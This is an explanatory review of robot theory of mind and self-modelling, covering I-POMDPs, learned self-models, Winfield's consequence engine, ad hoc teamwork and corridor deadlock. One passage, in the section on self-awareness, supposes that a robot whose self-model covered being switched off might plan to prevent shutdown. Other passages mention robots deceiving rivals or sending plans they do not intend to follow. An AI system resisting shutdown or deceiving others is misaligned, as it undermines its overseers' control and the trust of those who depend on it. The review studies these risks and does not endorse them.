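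Rabinowitz and colleagues also trained a version to state where an agent thinks each object is. It needed correct answers to learn from, so they had the agents report their own beliefs during training. The researchers doubt that this approach will scale, because observers in the real world rarely have access to what others believe. Robots from the same manufacturer may be an exception, since an engineer can copy a robot's map from its logs, but the map from a competitor's robot will not be available.

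The method needs a lot of data. Mao and colleagues report a calculation by Julian Jara-Ettinger, one of Baker's co-authors, that the network needed 32 million samples to infer goals about as well as a six-month-old infant. An infant learning this way would need 175,000 labelled demonstrations a day. Bianco and Ognibene (2019) point out in *Functional advantages of an adaptive Theory of Mind for robotics* that the observer also had a complete view of the grid. Of the seven designs for social robots they compared, including this network, six dealt with false beliefs in some way, but none had the robot look for information it was missing.

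### Beliefs about beliefs

Two agents that model each other need nested beliefs. The main mathematical framework for these is the interactive POMDP (I-POMDP), introduced in 2005.

*A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2011) explains this with a game. An agent faces two doors. Opening one wins a prize worth 10 points, and opening the other, which hides a tiger, loses 100. The agent can also listen for the tiger's growl, which loses 1 point and identifies the correct side 85% of the time. An agent with one move left should open a door only if it is more than 90% sure where the tiger is. One growl makes it only 85% sure, but a second growl from the same side makes it 97% sure.

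Now a second agent faces the same doors, and the tiger moves to a random side whenever either agent opens one. If the other agent opened a door between the two growls, the first growl is no longer useful, and the listener can again be only 85% sure where the tiger is. The listener can also listen for creaking doors, but creaks are an imperfect clue too. It can do better by working out whether the other agent has heard enough growls to open a door. This depends on what the other agent believes about the tiger, which depends on whether that agent thinks the listener has opened a door.

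An I-POMDP handles this by including a model of the other agent in the state of the world. The listener keeps a probability for each combination of the tiger's location and a possible model of the other agent, which covers that agent's beliefs, goals and senses. A level-0 agent has beliefs only about the physical world and treats other agents' actions as noise. A level-1 agent also has beliefs about level-0 agents. A level-2 agent has beliefs about level-1 agents, including what those agents believe about it. In the hiding example, a level-0 searcher assumes that muddy tracks lead to the hider, a level-1 hider expects this and lays a false trail, and a level-2 searcher suspects that the trail is false.

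The amount of computation grows quickly with depth. A level-3 agent must predict what each possible level-2 agent would do, which requires considering every level-1 agent that each of those might be modelling, and so on down. With M candidate models at each level and a depth of l, the number of POMDPs to solve grows as M to the power l. With ten candidates per level, there are ten problems at depth one, a hundred at depth two and a thousand at depth three. Each problem can be very hard to solve.

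Nesting without limit is not computable, because the agent would have to model how another agent models it, including the calculation it is in the middle of. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi compare this to the halting problem, which is to determine for every program whether it will ever stop, and which no program can solve. A real agent therefore has to stop at some level of nesting, and it may fail to predict an opponent that goes deeper.

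Designers limit the depth of this reasoning in several ways, the simplest of which is to stop at a low level. *NestRL* (2026), a training method for robots that work with people, goes no further than level 2, where the robot reasons about a person who is adapting to the robot's possible behaviours. The method assumes that people reason about the robot, which they do not always do.

Another way is to sample. Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz (2014), in *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs*, represent the beliefs at each level by a limited number of guesses, and update only these. This makes beliefs easier to track, but it does not reduce the number of possible plans. Planning ahead also takes a lot of computation in other approximations, including one that *Interactive POMDP Lite* (2013) examines, where the size of the agent's beliefs grows exponentially with how far ahead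 the other agent plans.

*AutoToM* (2025), a system that automates inverse planning, reduces the computation most. It samples only one possible state at each level, so an extra level adds one more problem instead of multiplying the total by ten. But a single sample discards the other agent's uncertainty. If that agent is evenly split between two doors, the system treats it as having settled on one.

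### What deeper reasoning adds for robots

*Implicit Coordination using Active Epistemic Inference for Multi-Robot Systems* (Bramblett, Reasoner and Bezzo, 2025) tested whether higher-order reasoning helps robots that cannot exchange messages. Each robot keeps a probability for every way the team might divide up its tasks, estimated from the distance or angle between each robot and each task. In first-order reasoning, a robot uses only its own view of the others. In second-order reasoning, it also considers what the others can conclude about it from their positions, and in third-order reasoning, what they can conclude about one another.

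The robots choose moves that bring them closer to a goal and also reduce uncertainty about who is doing what. As a result, they take exaggerated paths. For example, a robot with two equally distant meeting points ahead swings wide towards one, so that its partners can tell early where it is heading.

In one set of simulations, teams of two to five robots had to gather at one of several points without agreeing beforehand on which one. Some could measure only distances and others only angles. The researchers ran 50 trials for each combination of team size and number of points. Robots with higher-order reasoning succeeded more often, and their success rate fell only slightly as teams grew, while that of first-order robots fell steeply. In a second set of simulations, two to eight robots shared out 20 to 45 tasks. Deeper reasoning made little difference to pairs, but teams of four or more finished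 sooner because fewer robots went to the same task. The benefit therefore appeared in larger teams, where there are more partners to misread but the reasoning also takes the most computation. Eight robots and 45 tasks allow about 17 trillion assignments, so the robots had to narrow the choice to a few tasks at a time.

Bramblett and colleagues also offer a proof that higher-order reasoning makes a robot's beliefs less variable. The proof relies on errors averaging out as the robot considers more partners' perspectives. But a robot works out those perspectives from its own measurements, so they may all share the same error, which averaging would not remove. The simulations are better evidence. The physical trials, with three or four wheeled robots in a space of 4 by 5.5 metres, were demonstrations without a success rate. A motion-capture system supplied the robots' positions, and the method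 assumes that every robot knows where all the tasks are and what sensors its partners have.

Other recent work has the same aim but is less concerned with physical robots. Pitliya, Çatal and colleagues (2025), in *Theory of Mind Using Active Inference*, describe agents that keep their own beliefs separate from those of others, which they infer from behaviour alone. Earlier methods of this kind relied on messages or on a task model shared by all the agents. *Level-2 Inverse Games for Inferring Agents' Estimates of Others' Objectives* (2025) nests inverse planning, so that an observer infers what one agent thinks another is trying to do. *A formal definition and meta-model for a machine theory of mind* (2026) still gives I-POMDPs as the way to model higher levels when an observer infers goals from behaviour.

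### Is there anything hidden to infer?

Jung accepts that inferring hidden states has led to major advances, but expects robots that depend on it to reach a plateau. Jung criticises three assumptions: that behaviour gets its meaning from the hidden states that cause it, that understanding others requires inference, and that a passive observer already has all the information needed. The classic false-belief task puts the child in the position of this passive observer. Jung would have robots treat each action partly as a probe, and repair the misunderstanding if the other agent misinterprets it.

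Most of Jung's examples, such as the raised hand, involve people, but the first assumption is safer for robots. If a delivery robot has bay 4 stored as its destination, it is going to bay 4 whether or not anyone responds, and an observer that infers bay 5 is wrong. This is clearest for robots with explicit maps and goals. A robot that uses a neural network to turn camera images directly into motor commands may have no stored destination. Even the agents in Rabinowitz's grid could report their beliefs only because the researchers had added an output for this, and those reports did not affect the agents' actions.

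Jung's point about passive observers applies to robots. In the example with the wall, an observer that only watches can never get past 83.3%, but one that can move the wall may find the answer in a single trial. Some of Bramblett's robots did something similar when they made small movements to become more certain before committing to a goal. They were probing and modelling hidden beliefs at the same time, so a designer can use both.

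Robots can also get stuck in ways that support Jung's emphasis on repair. He and colleagues describe how one robot arm may misread the other's movement and react unnecessarily. The other arm then responds to this reaction, and the two can keep adjusting to each other without finishing the task. To fix this, the researchers had the arms exchange their internal summaries of the scene once before each decision and bring these closer together. People cannot reveal their hidden states this directly. The exchange made no clear difference when the arms poured coffee beans, with 14 full successes in 15 trials compared with 13 without it. In a harder demonstration, the arms had to push a T-shaped block without turning it, although one side dragged more than the other. They succeeded fully with the exchange and only partly without it.

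Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi assume that agents cannot observe each other's models, but two robots with the same software know each other's program exactly. Each then has one candidate program to consider at every level instead of ten. It still has to work out what its partner has seen, because identical programs with different camera views will have different beliefs. Shared code also doesn't end the regress. If each program starts by simulating the other, neither will ever reach its second step, so designers still have to limit the number of levels.

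If robots also send each other their maps and plans, they have little left to infer, provided the messages arrive and are true. Bramblett and colleagues mention settings where robots can't count on messages because there is no network, the connection is unreliable, or transmitting is a security risk. Robots from different manufacturers may also have no common format. A rival can send a plan it doesn't intend to follow. If an honest robot and a dishonest one are equally likely to send the same message, the observer should give it no weight under Bayes' rule and has to go back to watching how the other robot moves.

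## What changes when a robot has a model of itself?

To predict another machine from its movements, a robot needs some idea of how such machines behave, and the easiest machine for it to study is itself. It records every command it sends to its own motors and can observe the results, but it sees only the outward movements of other machines. Some roboticists therefore hope that a self-model, built to help a robot control its own body, can also help it predict other robots.

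Nearly every robot has some kind of self-model. Engineers usually write it from design drawings and equations for the joints, and it becomes inaccurate when a part bends or someone attaches a tool. A robot can instead learn its self-model by making many movements, often at random, and recording each command with the resulting sensor readings or camera images. A program then fits a model to these records. To plan, the robot tries out movements in the model and carries out only the best one. It also keeps comparing the model's predictions with the results. If the gap becomes much larger than usual, the body has probably changed, and the robot collects new data and refits the model.

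### Learning a body from its movements

Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson demonstrated this whole cycle at Cornell University in 2006, on a four-legged robot with eight motorised joints and two tilt sensors. The robot had no description of how its parts were connected. After each movement, a program simulated 15 candidate bodies that might explain the tilt readings so far. It then searched for the movement for which the candidates' predicted tilt readings differed most, and the robot performed that movement next. The result was bound to count against some candidates, so it was more informative than the result of a random movement.

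After 16 well-chosen movements, the robot had found the right arrangement of limbs in 13 of 30 attempts, compared with 7 and 8 for two versions that moved at random. Although most attempts failed, the best model was good enough to plan a gait that moved the robot forward without practice on the real floor. The researchers then removed part of a leg. The robot's new estimate of the leg's length was off by 2.2 centimetres on average, compared with 4.6 and 5.6 for the random versions, and it found a different gait that kept it moving.

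The designers had supplied much of this knowledge. In the 2019 Quanta Magazine interview *Curious About Consciousness?*, Lipson said that the team lacked the computing power to start from nothing and had to give the robot rules of physics such as F = ma.

Robert Kwiatkowski and Lipson later had a robot learn a self-model without giving it any physics. Their arm at Columbia University had four joints and made about a thousand random movements. Evarts reports in *A Step Closer to Self-Aware Machines* (2019) that after less than 35 hours of training, the self-model matched the real arm to within about four centimetres, an error large enough to miss a small object. The arm used the model to pick up objects and drop them into a container. It succeeded every time when it could correct its position between steps, but only 44% of the time when it relied on the model alone.

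The team then swapped one part of the arm for a deformed one. Lipson told Quanta Magazine that the tip landed 16 centimetres from its target instead of within four, so the robot could detect the damage at once. To refit its model, the robot started from the old one and needed only a tenth of the original period of random movement.

A model of only the arm's tip can't predict whether the elbow will hit a shelf. In *Full-Body Visual Self-Modeling of Robot Morphologies*, Chen, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2021) trained a network on the whole body of a similar arm. The network takes the joint angles and any point in space, and returns the distance from that point to the robot's surface. To reach for an object, a program adjusts the joint angles until the distance to the object falls to zero. To check for collisions, it tests whether the robot would touch points on an obstacle.

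Five depth cameras recorded the training data as the robot moved through 7,888 poses, at about eight seconds each, for a total of more than 17 hours. The predictions were accurate to about 1% of the workspace. In a simulated test with 100 targets and an obstacle, the planner predicted a safe path to 95 of the targets, and 92 of these paths reached the target without a collision.

This model could also help identify a fault. The researchers unplugged one motor, leaving its joint at 90 degrees. A program then inferred, from a single three-dimensional view, the joint angles that best explained the body's shape. The inferred angle for that joint was always about 90 degrees, whatever the command, which pointed to a broken motor. When the researchers attached a plastic stick instead, the inferred angles matched the commands but the shape did not, which pointed to a change in the body. The team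 considered only these two faults, and never both at once. Refitting the model took 50 new poses and about eight minutes of computation.

Hu, Lin and Lipson (2023), in *Teaching Robots to Build Simulations of Themselves*, replaced the five depth cameras with one ordinary camera. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the work in 2025. The model predicts the robot's silhouette for any set of joint angles, and training reduces the difference between the predicted and real silhouettes. Each four-jointed arm learned its shape from 10,000 small images. When the researchers fitted one arm with a bent link, the model's predictions no longer matched the images, and retraining on new images corrected them.

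According to the abstract, the method needs no prior knowledge of how the joints move, but the designers wrote the rotations of the first two joints into the model. They also painted the arms black and blue and placed them against a plain background so that software could find the robot by its colour. All the error figures come from comparing flat silhouettes, so they measure only indirectly how well the model captures the body in three dimensions.

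More recent work relaxes some of these conditions. *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (2026), a survey, describes a legged robot with twelve joints that learned to predict its own motion from a single first-person camera. In *Analytic Robot Self-Model* (2026), a robot learns the axes of its joints, which describe its body more explicitly than a network that can only be queried about points in space.

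Robots can also recover from damage without a self-model. *Damage Adaptation in Seconds for Architected Materials* (2026) compares self-modelling with methods that adjust the robot's control program directly, without first modelling the damaged body. Those methods often assume that the damaged robot still behaves much like the intact one did in simulation. Self-modelling needs a lot of data but can handle much larger changes.

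### Which body is mine?

Each Columbia arm was the only moving thing in its cameras' view. A robot working beside others must first identify which body in view is its own. In *Proprioceptive-visual correspondence enables self-other distinction in humanoid robots*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) gave this problem to a humanoid with 29 joints, without giving it any information about its appearance.

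Their method relies on timing. The robot's joint readings should fit one of the silhouettes in a picture taken at the same moment, but they probably won't fit any silhouette from another moment, when the robot was in a different pose. One network turns the joint readings into a list of numbers, and another does the same for each silhouette. Training makes the lists similar when they come from the same moment and dissimilar when they don't, without anyone labeling which silhouette is the robot's. The software gives nearly all the weight to the better match in each picture, so a silhouette whose similarity score is just 0.01 higher gets about 28 times the weight. When the researchers weighted both silhouettes equally, accuracy in scenes with a person fell from 99.7% to 75.1%.

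The robot also picked itself out from an identical robot 99.5% of the time, though only in simulation. Two leading general-purpose text-and-image models given the same scenes and joint angles scored about 60%, where guessing would give 50%. But the researchers paired the two robots' poses at random. If two real robots ran the same routine in step, both would match the joint readings, and one would have to make an unusual movement to tell which body was its own.

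Mistakes at this stage carry over into the self-model. When the researchers swapped the two bodies in a tenth of the training pictures, the model began to predict faint body parts where the other agent stood. With half of them swapped, the overlap between predicted and real silhouettes fell from 0.90 to 0.11, where 1 is a perfect match. The robot did as well when trained on its own choices as when trained on perfect labels. In the physical tests, it got its hand within ten centimetres of a small lamp in 44 of 50 trials, and in 10 of 14 when it had to reach through a hole in a board. The camera stood in front of the robot throughout, and a robot walking around a factory could not rely on having one there.

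### Putting oneself in another robot's place

A robot can make predictions about another robot by changing the inputs to its self-model. Suppose one arm has to work out whether an identical arm across the table can reach a cup. It gives its self-model the cup's position relative to the other arm's base and searches for joint angles that would bring the hand there. If there are none, the other arm can't reach the cup. To predict what the other arm will do, the first arm also has to run its own planner on the other arm's view and likely goal.

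A robot with a full-body model of itself and a model of the box it is hiding behind can also calculate whether its raised arm would be visible from where a searcher stands. None of these self-modelling teams tested this, but it follows from a model that predicts which points in space the body will fill. The calculation could help a robot signal clearly to a partner, and a deceptive robot would need it to choose what a rival sees.

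Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics at the University of the West of England, has built robots that simulate themselves and others before they act. *Experiments in Artificial Theory of Mind* (Winfield, 2018) presents this as a working version of the simulation account. The simulator, which Winfield calls a consequence engine, contains models of the robot and its surroundings, along with an exact copy of the robot's control program. According to *Experiments in artificial culture*, it typically tests 30 possible next actions every half second, simulating each one 10 seconds into the future. It therefore has to run 600 times faster than real time.

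Robohub describes the engine as a governor that blocks actions with bad predicted outcomes and lets the robot's ordinary control program choose among the rest. Designers decide which outcomes count as bad, such as a collision, harm to somebody else or a breach of an industrial standard.

In the corridor experiment, one robot with this engine had to get past five others without bumping into any of them. It simulated how nearby robots would probably move and whether its options for avoiding them would be safe. Scientific American's *How to Make a Robot Use Theory of Mind* reports that the robot took 50% longer to cross than when it drove straight for the other end without anticipating the others' movements. Winfield called the work "far from a complete solution". Safety may justify the slower travel, but a robot that simply kept a wider distance might have been just as safe. Comparing the two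 would show what the simulation adds.

The rescue experiment used the same engine but changed which outcomes counted as bad. In *Towards an ethical robot*, Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014) had the robot predict when a second robot, standing in for a person, was about to come to harm. If the engine blocks every action that lets this happen, the only actions left are those that head the other robot off. The robot sometimes put itself at risk to protect the other. *Artificial consciousness* gives the example of a robot moving between a ditch and a person walking towards it.

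When two robots were in danger at once, the rescuer could switch back and forth between them. Winfield (2014) describes a run in which it saved neither. This is probably because the engine decides afresh every half second, without considering its last choice, so a small change in the other robots' positions can reverse the decision. The rescue could therefore fail even if each simulation were accurate. Winfield called the robot "minimally ethical" but did not claim that an ethicist would accept the description.

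Henny Admoni, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University who was not involved in the work, told Scientific American that a robot using explicit simulation can also explain why it did something. Winfield planned to have one robot announce an action and another interpret the announcement by simulating that action. The second robot could then compare the announcement with what the first robot does.

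### Learning about beliefs from one's own

Winfield's engine simulates movements and their outcomes, but it can't directly access what another robot believes. Rabinowitz's network could learn to report beliefs only because other agents supplied theirs during training. In *Robot Learning Theory of Mind through Self-Observation*, Bianco and Ognibene (2022) proposed that a robot could learn from its own beliefs instead, which it can access whenever it carries out a task.

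They tested this in simulation, on walled grids the same size as Rabinowitz's. An agent with the same small field of view had to find a target on a map that also held three identical-looking objects. As the agent searched, its planner kept a probability for each square where the target might be. A separate network received up to five steps of the agent's movements, as an outside observer would see them, and learned to predict which object was the target. One version of the network also had to reproduce the planner's probabilities.

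The network uses the robot's planner only to get the right answers during training. It doesn't run the planner when it watches somebody else, so this isn't quite simulation. Bianco and Ognibene point out that not running it then could save computation and avoid interference between acting and observing.

Learning beliefs helped modestly. After 750 runs, the network that learned them found the target 69.5% of the time, compared with 67.6% for the network that didn't. The difference was larger when the agent could not yet see the target and all three lookalikes were in view. In that case, the scores after 450 runs were 58.2% and 51.1%. But with only 150 runs, learning beliefs appeared to make predictions slightly worse overall, and after 9,000 it helped little.

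When all three lookalikes lay along the agent's route to a target it couldn't see yet, the two networks were right only 16.6% and 11.6% of the time after 750 runs, worse than the 25% expected from guessing. An agent walking towards an object looks much the same whether it wants that object or is only going past it.

The researchers then had the networks observe agents with weaker planners, which took up to four times as long to find the target. The network that had learned beliefs dropped from 69.5% to 65.8%, so most of what it had learned from one planner carried over to another. Its lead over the other network shrank from 1.9 percentage points to 0.8, and disappeared with more training data. These agents had the same field of view and task as before, so the study doesn't show what happens when the other agent has different sensors or a different goal.

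### When the other robot is different

A robot can best use its self-model to predict another robot when both came from the same production line and do the same job. Even then, wear can make the two differ. If a robot arm bends a link and refits its self-model to match, it will predict an undamaged arm of the same design badly unless it has kept the old model.

Differences between robots' bodies can quickly produce large prediction errors. Suppose a robot moves at 10 centimetres per second and assumes that its neighbour does too, when the neighbour moves at 15. By the end of Winfield's ten-second window, the prediction is off by half a metre. Differences in sensors cause other errors. For example, a robot might wrongly expect green paint to hide it from a searcher that uses infrared.

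When a robot uses its model of itself to predict another robot, a wrong assumption about the other's goals may be an especially serious error, because it can reverse the prediction. A robot trying to get through a corridor will assume that an oncoming robot is also trying to get through, and predict that it will move aside. If the other robot's job is to guard the corridor, it will block the way instead. Rivals are the most likely to have different goals, and an observer is also least likely to know how they are designed.

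A robot can repair its self-model by comparing its commands with the results, but it can't refit that model to another robot in the same way, because it doesn't have the other robot's commands. If the self-model predicts the other robot's behavior badly, the observer can tell that something is different, but not what. A robot that turns left unexpectedly may have a bent wheel, have a different goal or see something that the observer can't. To distinguish these explanations, the observer has to use inverse planning, in which its self-model is one candidate among many, though often a sensible one to try first.

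Hand-built simulations have the same problem from the start. *Artificial consciousness* describes an architecture, drawing on Winfield's, that contains a limited, hand-built model of human behaviour, and identifies the need to build such models as the approach's weakness.

### Self-awareness and the wish to survive

Lipson told Quanta Magazine that a system that can simulate itself is to some degree self-aware, and that the degree depends on how accurate the simulation is and how far ahead it reaches. On this view, a robot predicting where its hand will move is doing the same kind of thing as a person wondering why they exist, but over a shorter span of time. When the full-body model appeared, Lipson told Columbia Engineering that self-modelling was "a primitive form of self-awareness", though "trivial compared to that of humans".

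The main objection to Lipson's definition is that philosophers mean something else by self-awareness. He replies that his definition can be measured and theirs tend to be vague. That is a good reason to use it in a laboratory, but it doesn't show that his definition and theirs describe the same thing. The definition is also awkward because Lipson's benchmark for a learned self-model is one that engineers write by hand. If accurate self-simulation is enough for self-awareness, an ordinary factory robot with a good hand-written model is already somewhat self-aware, and learning adds only independence from the engineer.

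The idea of a single scale is also doubtful. A robot that could simulate its body a year ahead would not necessarily have any experience or any view about its own existence. Lipson acknowledges that it is "completely a leap of faith" to expect this work to reach human-level cognition. His lab is also trying to model a robot's own thinking, and he expects the two lines of work to converge.

Other researchers give prediction a smaller role. *The Role of Autobiographical Memory in the Development of a Robot Self* treats the ability to predict the results of one's own actions as one component of an "ecological self", alongside a memory of the robot's own past. In a chapter of *The Computer After Me* (2014), Winfield also links internal models with self-awareness, but defines them by their function, which is to let a robot work out what would happen if it took a certain action. Chen, Gao and colleagues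 use a similarly practical definition for the humanoid that learned to recognise itself, in which the self is whichever visible body changes in agreement with the robot's internal readings.

The newest claim from Lipson's lab concerns robots that were not given a self-model. Jhunjhunwala, Goldfeder and Lipson (2026), in *Evidence of an Emergent "Self" in Continual Robot Learning*, trained simulated four-legged robots to walk, turn on the spot and hop, one after another, over many cycles. They grouped the artificial neurons that tended to be active together. The largest group, about 80 of the 150 neurons in the first layer, changed noticeably less than the rest when the task changed. Controllers trained only to walk had no such clear stable group. Freezing the stable group while the robot learned something new did less harm than freezing an equal number of other neurons, while damaging it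 did more harm than damaging others. The pattern also appeared in a six-legged robot and an arm.

The researchers call this stable group a "self" because the body is what all the tasks have in common. But the floor, gravity and the format of the sensor readings were also the same in every task the walking robots learned, and a group of neurons that handled any of these would also be stable and useful. A stronger test would be to change the body but not the task and see whether this group is the one that reorganises. Jhunjhunwala and colleagues suggest studying robots whose bodies are repaired or extended, and say they are not claiming to have found consciousness.

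The robot from 2006 repaired its gait after losing part of a leg because its program searched for ways to move forward, and the old way no longer worked. Nothing in that program rewarded staying intact, though people may also see a wish to survive in the robot's recovery. A robot can predict harm to itself without avoiding it. Winfield's rescuer, for example, had a model of itself and sometimes chose the more dangerous path. Changing what the engine counts as bad could make the same robot protect itself first, or turn a helpful robot into a harmful one.

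A self-model could contribute to self-protection even in a robot with no wish to survive. A robot with a long task and an accurate self-model may predict that damage would stop it from finishing, and so choose plans that avoid it. If its model also covered being switched off, the robot might choose plans that prevent this for the same reason, unless its designers gave it some reason not to. The self-models in these experiments predict shapes and movements over seconds, so they cannot represent being switched off. Kwiatkowski and Lipson nevertheless warned, in Evarts's 2019 account, that self-awareness would make machines more resilient but also "implies some loss of control".

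## When does modelling one another help robots cooperate, and when is cooperation a risk?

Boyuan Chen, who led the Columbia experiments with the overhead camera, gives the example of two robots assembling a table. One might hold the tabletop while the other screws on the legs. The robot attaching the legs will soon need the top turned so it can reach the far corner. It could send a message, or its partner could notice that the second leg is nearly in place and start turning the top. A partner that can't predict what the other robot needs will wait, or reach for the same leg.

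Prediction adds little when robots can tell each other what they are about to do. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) note that agents with the same preferences can coordinate if one announces its action and the others follow, since none of them gains by lying or deviating. They expect difficulties to remain where decisions must be made in a split second, or where messages are slow, resource-intensive or private. If a robot moves at one metre per second and its last message is half a second old, it is half a metre from the position it reported. A partner that predicts its path can correct most of that error, unless the robot has turned since sending the message.

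A robot also can't report a problem it hasn't noticed. Chen told Craig (2021), in *Self-Aware Robots?*, that assembly-line robots might one day "sense when other robots are struggling" and go over to help. To do this, a robot would have to predict how its partner's work should go and notice when it goes differently.

### Working with an unfamiliar partner

Robots that train together can learn each other's habits, but a robot from another manufacturer has different ones. Researchers call cooperation with such a partner ad hoc teamwork. *Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2025) lists three assumptions behind it: the agents have not coordinated beforehand, the learner can't control its teammates, and the teammates are trying to cooperate. According to *The Collaboration Gap* (2025), the problem dates from 2005 and was formally defined in 2010. In one common approach, the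 robot uses Bayes' rule to infer which type of partner it has from a list of possible types. If every type on the list is helpful, the robot will mistake a saboteur for whichever type fits best.

In one example from *Generic-to-Specific Reasoning and Learning for Scalable Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2025), an agent and a human had to prepare breakfast, set out activities, serve snacks and clean the kitchen. They needed 28 steps when the agent predicted the human's actions and 34 when it didn't. Without prediction, the agent often chose the same action as the human, first when both chose the same cupcake, and this wasted steps. The comparison is based on a single run.

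Robots in a team may also learn to model their partners without being designed to. *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* (2025) studied simple networks that had memory but no component for modelling others. As the title indicates, the networks came to represent their partners only under some conditions, so training robots to cooperate doesn't guarantee they will model one another.

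The most detailed comparison on physical robots comes from Chen's later group at Duke University. In the pursuit game that Ji and colleagues used, the pursuers were slower than their opponents and had to ambush or surround them. One person taught the team by switching between pursuers and clicking where each should go next, while the other pursuers followed a fixed rule of chasing the nearest opponent in view. The person gave 40 minutes of guidance in total across ten combinations of team sizes.

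The table shows how often four simulated pursuers caught all their opponents in time.

| How the pursuers chose their moves | Three opponents | Four opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | 58.0% | 48.7% |
| Network that plans its own position five steps ahead | 85.1% | 81.3% |
| The same, with human guidance | 88.0% | 80.7% |
| The same, with guidance and teammates' predicted moves | 88.4% | 73.6% |
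| Guidance, using features learned by predicting the whole team | 94.7% | 94.2% |

Most of the improvement over the fixed rule came from planning further ahead, without any model of teammates. Human guidance alone made little further difference. It helped much more when the controller used what a network had learned by predicting the whole team's moves, which raised success against four opponents by 13.5 percentage points. But giving the controller the predicted moves themselves lowered success by about seven points. Ji and colleagues suspect that these predictions did not represent teammates at the right level. Errors in explicit predictions may also lead a controller that relies on them to make mistakes.

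On physical robots, the gain was greater for the larger team. Pairs that included a robot with the team model succeeded in 12 of 20 trials against one opponent and 11 of 20 against two, in each case one more than pairs following the fixed rule. Three pursuers against three opponents succeeded in 16 of 20 trials with the team model and 11 of 20 with the fixed rule. A difference of five successes in so few trials could be chance. The researchers didn't test human guidance without the team model on physical robots, so the guidance may account for part of the gain. Still, the pattern matches Bramblett and colleagues' simulations, where deeper reasoning helped larger teams more than pairs.

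### Two robots in a corridor

Two robots meet head-on in a corridor with room for both. Each predicts that the other will keep going, so each moves aside, and they end up facing each other again. Both then move back. Johnson (2019), in *The Colliding Reciprocal Dance Problem*, calls this a "Reciprocal Dance" and notes that it is usually just a nuisance for pedestrians. Vehicles can't stop or change direction instantly, so for them it can end in a serious or fatal collision.

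Deeper reasoning doesn't help if both robots reason to the same level. Suppose both start in lane A and can move to lane B. A level-0 robot, which doesn't model the other, stays in A. A level-1 robot expects the other to stay, so it moves to B. A level-2 robot expects the other to move to B, so it stays in A. Two level-1 robots therefore meet again in B, and two level-2 robots meet in A. Under this rule, the robots pass each other only if one reasons to an odd level and the other to an even one.

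Designers can use this by limiting the two robots to different levels. If one stays at level 0 and the other at level 1, the first drives straight on and the second gives way. These limits act as roles, and they work as long as the roles are assigned before the robots meet.

Robots can also get in each other's way by correcting too much. *NH-TTC* (2019) describes how each robot swerves far enough to avoid the collision by itself, ignoring that the other is doing the same. The way ahead now looks clear, so both turn back towards their goals, which puts them on a collision course again. They repeat this, moving jerkily, until they pass each other. The usual remedy is for each robot to make half of the correction.

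*3-D Reciprocal Collision Avoidance on Physical Quadrotor Helicopters with On-Board Sensing* (2014) used this rule on flying robots that relied on their own sensors and exchanged no messages. The rule guarantees safety only if both robots measure exactly the same relative position and speed and each makes its half of the avoiding move, but measurements from real sensors never match perfectly. Robots are most likely to keep dodging into each other's way when they approach head-on, because neither side is obviously the right one to pass on and small errors can lead them to choose incompatible sides.

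### Breaking the tie

The simplest way to break a tie is to choose at random. If two robots each pick a lane by coin toss, they have an even chance of picking different lanes, and a one in eight chance of still being blocked after three attempts. But a fast robot may not have time for three attempts.

*Proactive Opinion-Driven Robot Navigation around Human Movers* (2022) instead has the robot amplify any slight preference it already has. Let *z* be the robot's preference, positive for one side, negative for the other and zero when it is undecided. When the oncoming person doesn't react, the preference changes at the rate

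d*z*/d*t* = −*d z* + *u* tanh(*α z*)

Here *d* is how quickly a preference fades, *u* is how strongly the robot attends to the encounter, and *α* is how strongly an existing preference reinforces itself. For small preferences, tanh(*αz*) is close to *αz*, so the preference changes at a rate of about (*αu* − *d*)*z*. If *u* is below *d*/*α*, the preference fades and the robot stays undecided. Above that value, even a tiny preference grows until the robot commits to a side. For example, with *d* = 1, *α* = 2 and *u* = 1, a small preference at first doubles about every 0.7 units of time, then levels off at about 0.96.

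This guarantees that the robot won't remain undecided in front of a person who walks straight at it. Two robots need more than this guarantee, because both could commit to the same lane. *Opinion-Driven Decision-Making for Multi-Robot Navigation through Narrow Corridors* (Alghamdi and Park, 2025) applies the same kind of model to several robots and treats the passage as a game, so that each robot's choice depends on those of the others. The robots have no central controller and exchange no explicit messages.

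Robots can settle who goes first by amplifying small differences, but this makes the order hard to predict. In *Neuromorphic Decision Dynamics for Deadlock-free Safe Navigation in Congested Environments* (2026), six small wheeled robots crossed one another's paths without messages or fixed priorities. Each sped up or slowed down from a normal speed of 0.2 metres per second according to its current decision. The robots' starting positions differed by only 0.8 to 2.5 centimetres between two runs, yet the robot that passed first in one run passed last in the other. The method would therefore be poorly suited to cases where a particular robot must go first, such as one making an urgent delivery.

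A convention makes encounters predictable. If every robot keeps to its own right, two that meet head-on can pass without modelling each other. Robots can learn such a rule by themselves. In *Asymmetric physics enables efficient learning in quadrupedal robot swarms* (2026), four-legged robots learned to yield to the right, which let groups coming from opposite ends cross a narrow bridge. The training objective did not reward taking turns or following others. The researchers suggest that the habit spread because it reduced collisions and kept the robots moving.

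Robots can also learn to choose which side to pass on each time they meet. *Symmetry-Breaking in Multi-Agent Navigation* (2025) describes this choice with a winding number, which measures how far two paths turn around each other. As two robots pass, the line between them makes half a turn, clockwise or anticlockwise depending on the side. A learned planner chooses how to pass, and a separate controller works out the movements. The paper demonstrates the system on seven tabletop robots.

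When robots have time to talk, they can share information that their movements don't reveal. In *GameChat* (2025), robots with different hidden priorities exchange short messages in ordinary language to agree on whose task is more urgent, and that robot goes first. Without the exchange, they block each other. The method works well for robots that share an owner, but a rival firm has a reason to make its robot exaggerate its urgency.

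### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues divide the failures of groups of AI agents into three kinds, according to what the agents want and whether people want them to cooperate. Miscoordination occurs when agents share a clear objective but fail to act together to achieve it. The table-building robots miscoordinate if each predicts the other will hold the tabletop, so both let go and it falls.

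Conflict occurs when agents have at least partly different objectives and end up with an outcome that could be better for one without being worse for any other. Suppose two firms' delivery robots share a charging station. Each predicts that the other will occupy it, so each charges earlier and more often than it needs to. Both lose working time, and both would do better by taking turns. Accurate prediction contributes to the conflict here, because each robot charges early in response to a correct prediction about the other.

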